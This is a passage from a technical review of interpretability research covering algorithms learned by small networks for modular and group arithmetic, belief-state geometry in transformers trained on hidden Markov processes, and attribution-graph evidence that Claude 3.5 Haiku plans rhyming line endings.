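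They used the formulas to design two tests. *Distance irrelevance* takes the score of the right answer for every pair and divides the average spread among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b* by the spread among all pairs. It is low if the difference largely determines the score, as in a pizza network. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a score responds to small changes in the vector for *a* and in the vector for *b*. A pizza network averages the two vectors, so it should respond in the same way to changes in either. A clock network multiplies them, so its responses generally differ.

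| Network | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention | 0.17 | 99.4% |
| Ordinary attention | 0.85 | 33.4% |

The researchers then trained networks with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had clean circles. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a twisted curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain these networks. Their threshold for a clean circle was strict, so some of the remaining 66% may have had nearly clean circles.

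Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, disputed that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the total input to each neuron just before its ReLU. This input was approximately

cos(*wa* + φ<sub>1</sub>) + cos(*wb* + φ<sub>2</sub>)

If φ<sub>1</sub> = φ<sub>2</sub> in every neuron, the group receives only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The phases nearly always matched closely, with either constant or ordinary attention. The researchers also downloaded Zhong and colleagues' clock network and found that two dimensions, corresponding to the midpoint, explained more than 99% of the variance in one group's inputs. They concluded that the clock does not occur naturally. Only networks that had no attention and received the two vectors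 side by side kept the points separate.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. But they differ greatly in gradient symmetricity even though their neurons receive similar inputs, which suggests that ordinary attention contributes something that constant attention cannot.

### Representations or cosets

Chughtai and colleagues had meanwhile extended the circle algorithm to other groups. Their main network learned to combine permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible permutations, it had to output the one equivalent to doing the first and then the second.

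Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network uses the irreducible representations described in the previous section. It looks up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*) for the two operations, multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and gives each candidate *c* the score

tr(ρ(*ab*) ρ(*c*<sup>−1</sup>))

Here *c*<sup>−1</sup> is the operation that undoes *c*, and tr is the trace, the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. When *c* is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to give the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the clock is a special case.

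The permutations of five objects have seven irreducible representations, and the main network relied on two. One has one dimension and indicates whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, has four dimensions. The two together explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. When the researchers removed the part of the neurons' activity corresponding to ρ(*ab*) in the standard representation, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

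Chughtai and colleagues found the same signs of the algorithm in networks trained on six other groups, which supports weak universality. But 50 networks that differed only in their random seed learned different representations, and different numbers of them, which counts against strong universality. The researchers had also made a prediction based on simplicity, that networks would learn representations with at most four dimensions and would learn neither of the two four-dimensional ones consistently more often than the other. Instead, networks often learned five-dimensional representations, and they learned the standard representation clearly more often than the other four-dimensional one.

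In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort permutations into sets called *cosets*.

Addition modulo 6 is a simple example. Dividing by 2 sorts the numbers 0 to 5 by remainder into the cosets {0, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 5}, and dividing by 3 sorts them into {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The sum of 4 and 5 is odd because 4 is even and 5 is odd, so the answer is in {1, 3, 5}. Dividing 4 and 5 by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 2, which add up to a multiple of 3, so the answer is also in {0, 3}. Only 3 is in both sets. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, this method works whenever the divisors share no factors and multiply to the modulus.

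One coset of permutations contains every permutation that moves the object in place 1 to place 5. Suppose a neuron tests for this coset. The first permutation moves the object from place 1 to some place *i*, and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on *i*. The second permutation moves an object from some place *j* to place 5, and contributes the negative of the value for *j*. The contributions cancel exactly when *i* = *j*, which is when the object in place 1 ends up in place 5. If the total is positive, the neuron activates and lowers the score of every answer in the coset. A partner neuron with the signs reversed detects negative totals. There are 25 such cosets, one for each combination of starting and finishing places, and together they identify the permutation.

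Much of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fits both a network that multiplies matrices and one that counts cosets. Neurons that respond to cosets also concentrate on a few representations. The trace correlates with the number of cosets a candidate shares with the right answer, so the two methods give similar scores. Ablations that damage performance are also compatible with either method.

Other evidence favoured cosets. Most neurons' inputs barely varied within the cosets of some subgroup, which the matrix account does not predict. Neurons that responded to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. The average was −0.2% for neurons that responded to different but closely related subgroups and often shared a representation. Stander and colleagues also found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the one-dimensional case, where it amounts to multiplying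 +1s and −1s.

They also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value, |*x*|, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> to 4 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The coset account predicts an improvement, because a neuron that responds to both positive and negative totals no longer needs a partner. But a later team repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction. The results therefore support the account only weakly, although the interventions could have refuted it.

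### One structure behind both accounts

That later team, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the same neurons. The structure is easiest to picture with four objects, whose permutations correspond to the rotations and reflections that shuffle the corners of a tetrahedron. Choose a corner **b** and a direction **a**, and measure how far along **a** the corner lies after the operation *g*:

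*f*(*g*) = **a**<sup>T</sup>ρ(*g*)**b**

This function is a combination of entries of the matrix ρ(*g*), as Chughtai and colleagues observed. It also has the same value for every operation that sends the corner to the same place, and those operations form a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues proved that any function with both properties has this form. For five objects, the standard representation permutes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

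The structure also explains which representations networks learn most often. A full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points that the representation shuffles. The smallest set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for its four-dimensional alternative, so their circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by the size of this set also ranks them by how often networks learned them. Simplicity therefore did predict which representations networks learned most often, but only under a measure that nobody had proposed beforehand.

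Like Yip and colleagues in their work on modular addition, Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a property of the network from its weights. They wrote a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy without trying every input. Of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed nothing. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, though this may be partly because its assumptions were too cautious.

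Many of the failures came from networks that actually departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points. All the networks had both properties the earlier teams had described, so two networks can share those properties and still combine their neurons differently.

Before training such networks, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated where they should end up. They assumed the embeddings would settle into a subspace that respects the symmetries of the task and can distinguish all 120 permutations. Only two subspaces of the smallest possible size, 16 dimensions, meet these conditions, one for each four-dimensional representation. In 20 networks trained normally, a median of 90.5% of the embedding's squared size ended up in one of these subspaces, compared with 13.3% at the start. The same subspace held the larger share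 in all 20 networks, and it matches the coset circuit.

Restricting the embeddings to this subspace from the start cut the median time to generalise from 64,050 steps to 150, so the subspace is important for learning as well as being where networks tend to finish. But it is easy to change which of the two candidate subspaces a network ends up using. When the researchers started ten networks with 18% of the embedding's squared size in the other subspace, all ten ended up using that one. Some of the original networks also matched the prediction only loosely. In 8 of the 20, the predicted subspace held between 33% and 58% of the embedding's squared size, yet these networks generalised fully.

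The prediction was made after earlier studies had shown which representations these networks tend to use. But the calculation used only the group's multiplication table, and gradient descent could have produced a different solution.

### Approximate cosets and the number of frequencies

Exact cosets don't seem to apply to addition modulo a prime, because a prime has no divisors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that a neuron responds to similarly but not identically.

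Modulo 66, the wave of a neuron with frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so the neuron gives the same value to 0, 6, 12 and so on, which form an exact coset. Modulo 67, adding 6 moves a number through 66/67 of a turn, almost back to where it started. The neuron therefore gives similar values to 0, 6 and 12, and to 61 and 55 on the other side of zero.

McCracken and colleagues argue that clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention all implement the same algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. In this algorithm, each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and adding the scores from all the frequencies identifies the number that fits every coset. As evidence, they found that networks trained modulo 66 learned frequencies that gave exact cosets more often than others. But they also noted that networks often learned only one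 such frequency, along with others that did not divide the modulus.

According to the theorem in an earlier section, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with log *n*, where *n* is the modulus. The same researchers tested this on all three types of network, using moduli that spanned several orders of magnitude and included primes, powers of two and numbers with many divisors. Logarithmic curves fitted the frequency counts well.

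They also found that a network's architecture determines whether it uses a few frequencies or all of them. Networks with one hidden layer that received each number as a single 1 among zeros learned all of the roughly *n*/2 frequencies, as maximum-margin theory predicts. Adding another hidden layer or a trainable table of embeddings reduced this to a handful. Nanda's transformer had trainable embeddings, which fits its use of only five frequencies.

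The test confirms the predicted growth, but McCracken and colleagues do not know why these changes have this effect. Their theorem can't explain it, because it shows that a few frequencies are enough but not that training will stop there. It also holds for networks that go on to learn every frequency.

### Evidence or a more abstract description

The universality that McCracken and colleagues report comes partly from their definitions. They prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets, but the proof requires only that the neurons' inputs be waves, and they acknowledge that every wave satisfies the definition. An approximate coset can also extend any number of steps around the circle, so finding one in a network shows little more than that the network uses waves.

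McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean the whole network's strategy, whereas Zhong and colleagues used it to mean how a network combines two numbers at each frequency. Clock and pizza networks can therefore use different algorithms by Zhong's definition but the same one by McCracken's.

The broader claim could still turn out to be false. Some of Zhong and colleagues' networks without circles may be counterexamples, and a network that had memorised the addition table would be one. But the claim omits differences that affect behaviour. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with a single circle, the pizza network failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Someone who knew only that both networks implemented the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem could not have predicted this.

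Moisescu-Pareja, Wu and their teams make a stronger case for universality, because they found that the networks share structure earlier researchers had missed. Their results support the weak version of universality for small networks trained on group operations. The strong version fails even for these networks, since changing only the random seed can change the representations a network learns.

### Multiplication as addition

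Modular multiplication provides a test on another task. The non-zero numbers modulo a prime *p* form a group under multiplication that has the same structure as addition modulo *p* − 1. If networks generally learn the representations of their group, a network trained to multiply should also use waves, but over a different ordering of the numbers.

Powers of 3 modulo 7 show how this works:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
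|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

A number's *discrete logarithm* is the exponent that produces it. We can multiply 4 by 5 by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5, to get 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

Earlier researchers had looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order and found that networks trained to multiply used every frequency. This suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer like Nanda's to multiply modulo 113, then analysed it with the numbers in both orders.

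| | Usual order | Order of discrete logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies that stand out in the embedding | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The pattern looked complex because researchers were looking for it in the wrong terms, as when they probed the Othello model for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". The idea also had a theoretical precedent, since *Grokking Modular Polynomials* had derived weights for multiplication that contained discrete logarithms.

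Nguyen found the same pattern for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven main frequencies. This supports weak universality on a task where earlier results had seemed to count against it. But the evidence comes only from patterns in weights and activations, with no ablations to show that the networks depend on them. When Nguyen varied the random seed for the prime 113, only about 80% of the networks showed the pattern, and what the others learned is unknown.

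## Belief states: an internal geometry predicted in advance

For transformers trained on hidden Markov processes, researchers started with a theory that let them calculate the shape a network's activations should form, without using anything from the network itself. The order was reversed for modular arithmetic, where researchers found the algorithm in the weights and later derived it from the training process.

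A *hidden Markov process* moves between a fixed set of states and emits a symbol at each step. The probabilities of the next state and symbol depend only on the current state. An observer sees only the symbols, and different states can emit the same symbol, so unlike with an Othello board, even a perfect observer usually has to estimate the state. The best estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each state, given every symbol so far. Researchers call this list the *belief state*.

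### Two updates by hand

Write the belief state as a row of numbers, η. For each symbol *x*, let *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. After seeing *x*, the observer's new belief is

η′ = η*T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (η*T*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

This formula applies Bayes' rule. For each state, the numerator adds up the probabilities of all the ways the process could have arrived there while emitting *x*. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

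Mess3 is a process with three states that emits the symbols A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the symbol that matches its resulting state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or one of the other two symbols, with probability 0.075 each.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is A, the beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose the second symbol is B.

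| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| After a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the chance of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Divided by the total (0.163) | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

The observer now favours state 2 only slightly, because the process rarely changes state and the B may have been a stray symbol from state 1. If B had come before A, the first two probabilities would be swapped.

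### Where the fractal comes from

Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Seeing an A moves every point towards the first corner. Even an observer who was certain of state 2 would then give state 1 a probability of 0.37. After any symbol, then, some state has a probability of at least 0.37, so no point lands in the middle of the triangle, where all three probabilities are close to 1/3.

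Each symbol maps the whole triangle, including the hole in the middle, onto a smaller, distorted triangle near one corner. The next symbol shrinks and copies the result again. After ten symbols, the belief states of the 59,049 possible histories form a *fractal*, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Not every process produces a fractal, and some have only a few reachable belief states.

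### Distinctions that matter only later

The theory behind this prediction, *computational mechanics*, also implies that a good predictor needs more than the probabilities of the next symbol. Consider a process that endlessly repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell which of the two was the random bit. In both cases the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so its probabilities don't distinguish what the two observers know.

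Suppose the third symbol is 0 in both cases. After 010, the cycle restarts, so the fourth symbol must be 0. After 100, the last 0 must have been the fixed one, so the fourth must be 1. A predictor that had stored only "50% each" after two symbols could not tell these cases apart.

This argument holds strictly for a recurrent network, which carries all its information about earlier symbols forward in its activations. A transformer can look back at earlier symbols and recompute what it needs, so the argument only makes it plausible that its activations will contain the information. The argument also doesn't imply that a linear probe could read the belief state. Someone had set a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicted one such process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

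### The fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They chose this process because its fractal would be hard to match by accident. They fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the final residual stream to the three belief probabilities. A plot of the map's output reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

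The fractal's detail emerged gradually during training, and the fit improved as the network's predictions did. A map fitted to 20% of the histories also worked on the other 80%. As a control, the researchers kept the fractal but shuffled which history belonged to which point. A map fitted to the shuffled data sent every history to the centre of the triangle, so a linear map can't produce this fractal from arbitrary activations.

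A post of the same title, published a month before the paper, called the fractal an a priori prediction. Nobody outside the team saw the prediction before the result, but the team had little room to adjust it because the process alone determines the shape. In this respect, the prediction is much firmer than those about the maze agent or Othello-GPT. *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* (2024), an explainer written in response, cautioned that the fractal in the network was very noisy and would be hard to spot without knowing what to look for.

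Mess3 can't test the claim about later symbols. With the numbers above, the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state 1), and B and C have the same relation to the other two states. Anyone who knows the next-symbol probabilities can therefore calculate the beliefs, so any network that predicts Mess3 well must carry the information needed to draw the fractal.

Shai and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The process has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. No single layer represented these beliefs well, but the activations of all the layers together did. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched the true distances with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between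 next-symbol probabilities. The researchers think that, before its final layer, a network can discard distinctions that don't affect the next symbol, which would explain why that layer did not represent the beliefs well.

This result supports the more surprising half of the theory, but the fit was less constrained. It used activations from four layers (256 numbers) to place at most 2,046 histories. The shuffled and held-out tests were run on Mess3.

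### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

The shuffling test does not rule out that a probe could recover much of the shape from a network that had not learned to track beliefs. Recent symbols largely determine the belief state, and almost any transformer's activations contain information about recent symbols. Probing an untrained network would show how much of the shape can be recovered this way, and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) includes this comparison in its benchmark.

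Shai and colleagues made no interventions and acknowledged that they had not tested how the network updates beliefs. Emneby, Yocum and Allen intervened on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They chose a new belief state, edited the activations so that the probe would decode that state, and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for it.

| How they chose the directions to edit | Error in reading beliefs | Error after editing |
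|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, as in the 2024 study | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the results of interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The directions that drew the fractal almost perfectly had virtually no effect on the output. The reason lies in how regression assigns weights. If the activations along a direction have variance σ², and *c* is their covariance with the belief, the weight on that direction is

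*w* = *c* / (σ² + λ/*n*)

where *n* is the number of examples and λ is the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose a direction barely varies, with σ² = 0.0001 and *c* = 0.001. Its weight is 10. A direction with σ² = 2 and *c* = 1 gets only 0.5, although it has far more to do with the belief. Setting λ/*n* to 0.01 cuts the first weight to about 0.1 and leaves the second almost unchanged. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

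With the penalty, edits mostly moved the predictions as the theory requires. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty's size by how well it steered the network, but they fitted each probe only to read beliefs, so it is informative that one of the probes also controlled the output. The network does use something close to the belief state. But both kinds of direction that worked for steering produced a visibly distorted triangle, with reading errors more than 30 times larger. The prediction therefore needs revising. The activations contain the fine detail of the published fractal, but the network acts on a rougher version.

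### What attention can compute

Belief updating works one symbol at a time, with each update depending on the last, but an attention layer processes all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) asked what a single-layer transformer does instead of updating sequentially.

They proposed that attention starts from the belief of someone who has seen nothing and adds a separate correction for each symbol, as though it were the only one seen. If *S*<sub>*d*</sub> is the current hidden state and *z*<sub>*s*</sub> the symbol at position *s*, the result is

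Pr(*S*<sub>*d*</sub>) + Σ<sub>*s*</sub> [Pr(*S*<sub>*d*</sub> | *z*<sub>*s*</sub>) − Pr(*S*<sub>*d*</sub>)]

For the sequence A, B in the worked example, this sum gives 0.51, 0.63 and −0.14, while the true beliefs are 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The sum ranks the states correctly, but its first two values are too high and its third is too low, and a probability cannot be negative. Activations can be negative, though, and the layer's second half, which works on each position separately, can correct the result.

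For Mess3, the theory predicts that a symbol's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* at each step, where *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other states. Attention weights in the trained networks closely followed this decay. Halfway through the layer, the activations formed the fractal that the formula predicts, which differs from the true belief geometry. The rest of the layer then warped this fractal into the true geometry.

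A sharper test comes when *x* is above 1/3. The factor is then negative, so influence should alternate between positive and negative, but attention weights can't go below zero. A network with one attention head should therefore fail to form the full geometry, and it did fail. A network with two heads formed the full geometry, with one head handling the positive terms and the other the negative ones.

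The halfway fractal matched well when each state emitted its preferred symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. The predicted sizes of the first two embedding vectors were also wrong. The team had noticed the decay in attention before deriving its exact form, so its agreement with the derivation is weaker evidence for the account than the failure with one head.

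### Several processes at once

Text and most other data come from many things changing at once. If five independent processes have three states each, there are 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combined states, and a belief about them needs 242 dimensions. Because the processes are independent, an observer can instead keep five separate beliefs of two dimensions each, ten in all, without losing information.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a transformer learns separate beliefs about each process or one joint belief about all of them. Each training token, from a vocabulary of 432, combined the outputs of five processes, so nothing in the data marked the parts. Capturing 95% of the variance in the activations would take 10 dimensions if the beliefs were separate and 135 if they were joint. In the trained network it took 11, and the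 parts occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. The result also held in networks wide enough to represent the joint belief.

The output layer may account for some of this. It produces log-probabilities, which add up for independent processes, so a network can predict the next token without the joint belief. This explanation doesn't apply to the team's other experiment, which replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. The noise links the parts, because an observer can't tell whether a given token carries information about all of them or none, so keeping separate beliefs loses information. At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to around ten dimensions within hundreds of steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they later expanded and the networks predicted better. This is good evidence of an inductive bias towards separate parts, at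 least early in training. The pattern was less clear in recurrent networks, especially wide ones.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to systems whose parts respond to each other's outputs. An observer who sees all the outputs still needs only a separate belief about each part. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both parts with an *R*² of at least 0.992. The researchers then replaced the belief about one part with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited prediction and the correct one for the new belief. The same edit did not work on every process they tried.

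Their predictions about the number of dimensions had mixed success. For three to five copies of Mess3 passing symbols round a ring, the networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as separate beliefs require. For another process, they used fewer. In a third experiment, separate beliefs needed eight dimensions, but the networks took 16 on average to reach 95% of the variance. When the researchers hid one part's outputs, the theory predicted that the beliefs would become entangled and need about 22 dimensions. The number did rise in all ten comparisons, but to an average of 27.

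### From small networks to language models

Researchers tested each of these networks on the process it was trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had to work out each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

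Some of that fit can arise even when there is no hidden state to track. Probes still did surprisingly well on most processes when the letters in the prompt were drawn independently of one another. But on two of the four families of processes, the activations held more information about beliefs than the next-letter probabilities could explain, and the surplus was larger where the theory predicted it would be.

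The researchers also wrote new beliefs into the last ten positions. In the final third of the layers, this moved the models' predictions close to those the new beliefs imply, while writing in random beliefs did not. For these edits, they fitted a map from beliefs to activations rather than from activations to beliefs, which avoids giving large weights to directions that barely vary. They could not establish whether the models use the part of a belief that matters only for later letters.

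In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpreted similar evidence differently. They trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state process and found that it attended mainly to a few recent symbols. Its output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that sees only the last eight symbols. In Qwen-3-1.7B, they could read belief states from the earliest layers, but for a slowly changing process, edits there had no effect. In OLMo-2-1B, which predicted poorly, they could read the beliefs, but no edit worked, even one that replaced the whole residual stream at a position. The most effective edits overall used predictions made from a window of recent symbols. They concluded that language models approximate the answer from such a window rather than carrying out optimal step-by-step inference.

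The two readings conflict less than they seem to. When old symbols lose their influence, a window of recent ones yields nearly the right belief, and the models in Balcells and colleagues' study typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five symbols. The attention layer in Piotrowski and colleagues' study also computes a sum over past symbols that gives older ones less weight. A network can approximate belief states this way without computing each belief from the previous one. The window's advantage in the editing experiments is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Dai and colleagues edited the window's prediction itself, which is already close to the model's output.

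Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so researchers can't use theory to predict which shape to look for. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity forms a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. Five of the 13 candidates passed a test of whether position within the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature does. None of three randomly assembled groups passed. Only one candidate, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model. It scored 0.42 on steering, against 0.36 for the best random group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

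## Rhyming verse: a language model that plans its line endings

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards for finishing whole levels, but a language model learns mostly by predicting the next token. One might therefore expect it to improvise rhyming verse, producing a plausible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic recalled in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that they had expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model released in October 2024, to write each line of rhyming verse "without much forethought" and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. They had set out to show that it didn't plan ahead. They published this guess only with the result, but it was specific enough to be proved wrong, because it implied that the model had two parallel paths meeting at the last word, one favouring words that make sense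 and the other favouring words that rhyme.

### Tracing a word back to its causes

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the model's computations hard to follow. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore built a *replacement model*, which keeps the attention layers but swaps the neurons for a much larger set of *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyme sound. Training adjusts the features until their combined output is close to the original neurons' output. The replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

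For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how much each active feature strengthens or weakens the others. If feature *s* has activation *a*<sub>*s*</sub> and its connection to feature *t* has weight *w*<sub>*st*</sub>, the total input to *t* is

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*<sub>*s*</sub>*w*<sub>*st*</sub>

Suppose a rhyme feature with activation 2 connects to a "rabbit" feature with weight 0.6, and a "carrot" feature with activation 1 connects to it with weight 0.5. The rhyme feature contributes 1.2 and the "carrot" feature 0.5, so the rhyme matters more. Researchers can trace the largest contributions back from the word the model wrote, discard the small ones and group similar features by hand.

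The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. In tests on a smaller language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only about 50% of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but they can't interpret these corrections. They also copy the original's attention patterns, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information from one token to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. An attribution graph therefore provides hypotheses, which researchers have to test by changing the features' contributions in the original model.

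### Writing towards a rabbit

The researchers asked Claude to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They traced "rabbit" back through the graph to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before Claude wrote any of that line.

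To test whether Claude used these features, Lindsey and colleagues edited them at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", which they had found in another poem, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They also suppressed both candidates and injected "green" at each token in turn, which changed the final word only at the line break.

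These edits show that the line break influences the ending, but Claude could have stored a word there without using it until the end of the line. So the researchers also traced the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features had promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude dropped the comparison and wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. This meets both requirements for planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025): a representation of a future token is active early, and it affects the tokens written before that token.

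Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly sampled poems, and Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Claude wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" when "green" was injected. One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents a meaning as well as a particular word.

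This success rate measures how often Claude writes towards a word the researchers inserted, not how often it chooses an ending in advance by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may improvise in the others, or the replacement model may lack the relevant features. The finding refutes the prediction that Claude always waits until the end of the line to choose a rhyme, but how often it plans is unknown.

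### Whether training favours improvisation

The guess that Claude would improvise treats each prediction as if training scored it separately. But in a transformer, attention carries activations from each position to later ones, so a computation at the line break can affect the loss at the rhyme. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made this explicit by writing the gradient of the total loss as

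∇*L* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*≥*i*</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>*j*</sub>/∂θ<sub>*i*</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>*j*</sub> is the loss at position *j*, and θ<sub>*i*</sub> is the weights as the network uses them at position *i*. The terms with *j* > *i* reward preparation for later positions. Training favours a computation that raises the loss at the line break by 0.01 but lowers the loss at the rhyme by 0.05.

A network may contain information that is useful for later tokens for two reasons. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something for a later token even though it doesn't help predict the next one. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, features that the network computes for the next token also happen to help with later ones. To separate the two, Wu and colleagues trained *myopic* networks, leaving out the training terms that reward preparing for later tokens. If an ordinary network achieves a much lower loss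 than a myopic one, pre-caching must matter.

They first used an artificial task in which the network usually had to repeat the current number, *x*, but occasionally had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for a small network, so it helps to compute each one when its number arrives. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this even when only 1% of the answers required the sum, which meant that about 90% of the sines were never needed (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

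Ordinary text gave a different result. The table shows the losses of three versions of GPT-2 with 124 million weights.

| Version | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of seeing earlier tokens, so breadcrumbs explain most of that benefit in this small model. But in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size.

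Later work also suggests that how far ahead a network prepares depends on the task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, the features most useful for predicting up to five tokens ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), networks trained on sequences from an artificial grammar mostly prepared for the next few tokens, while networks trained to find paths also prepared for later steps.

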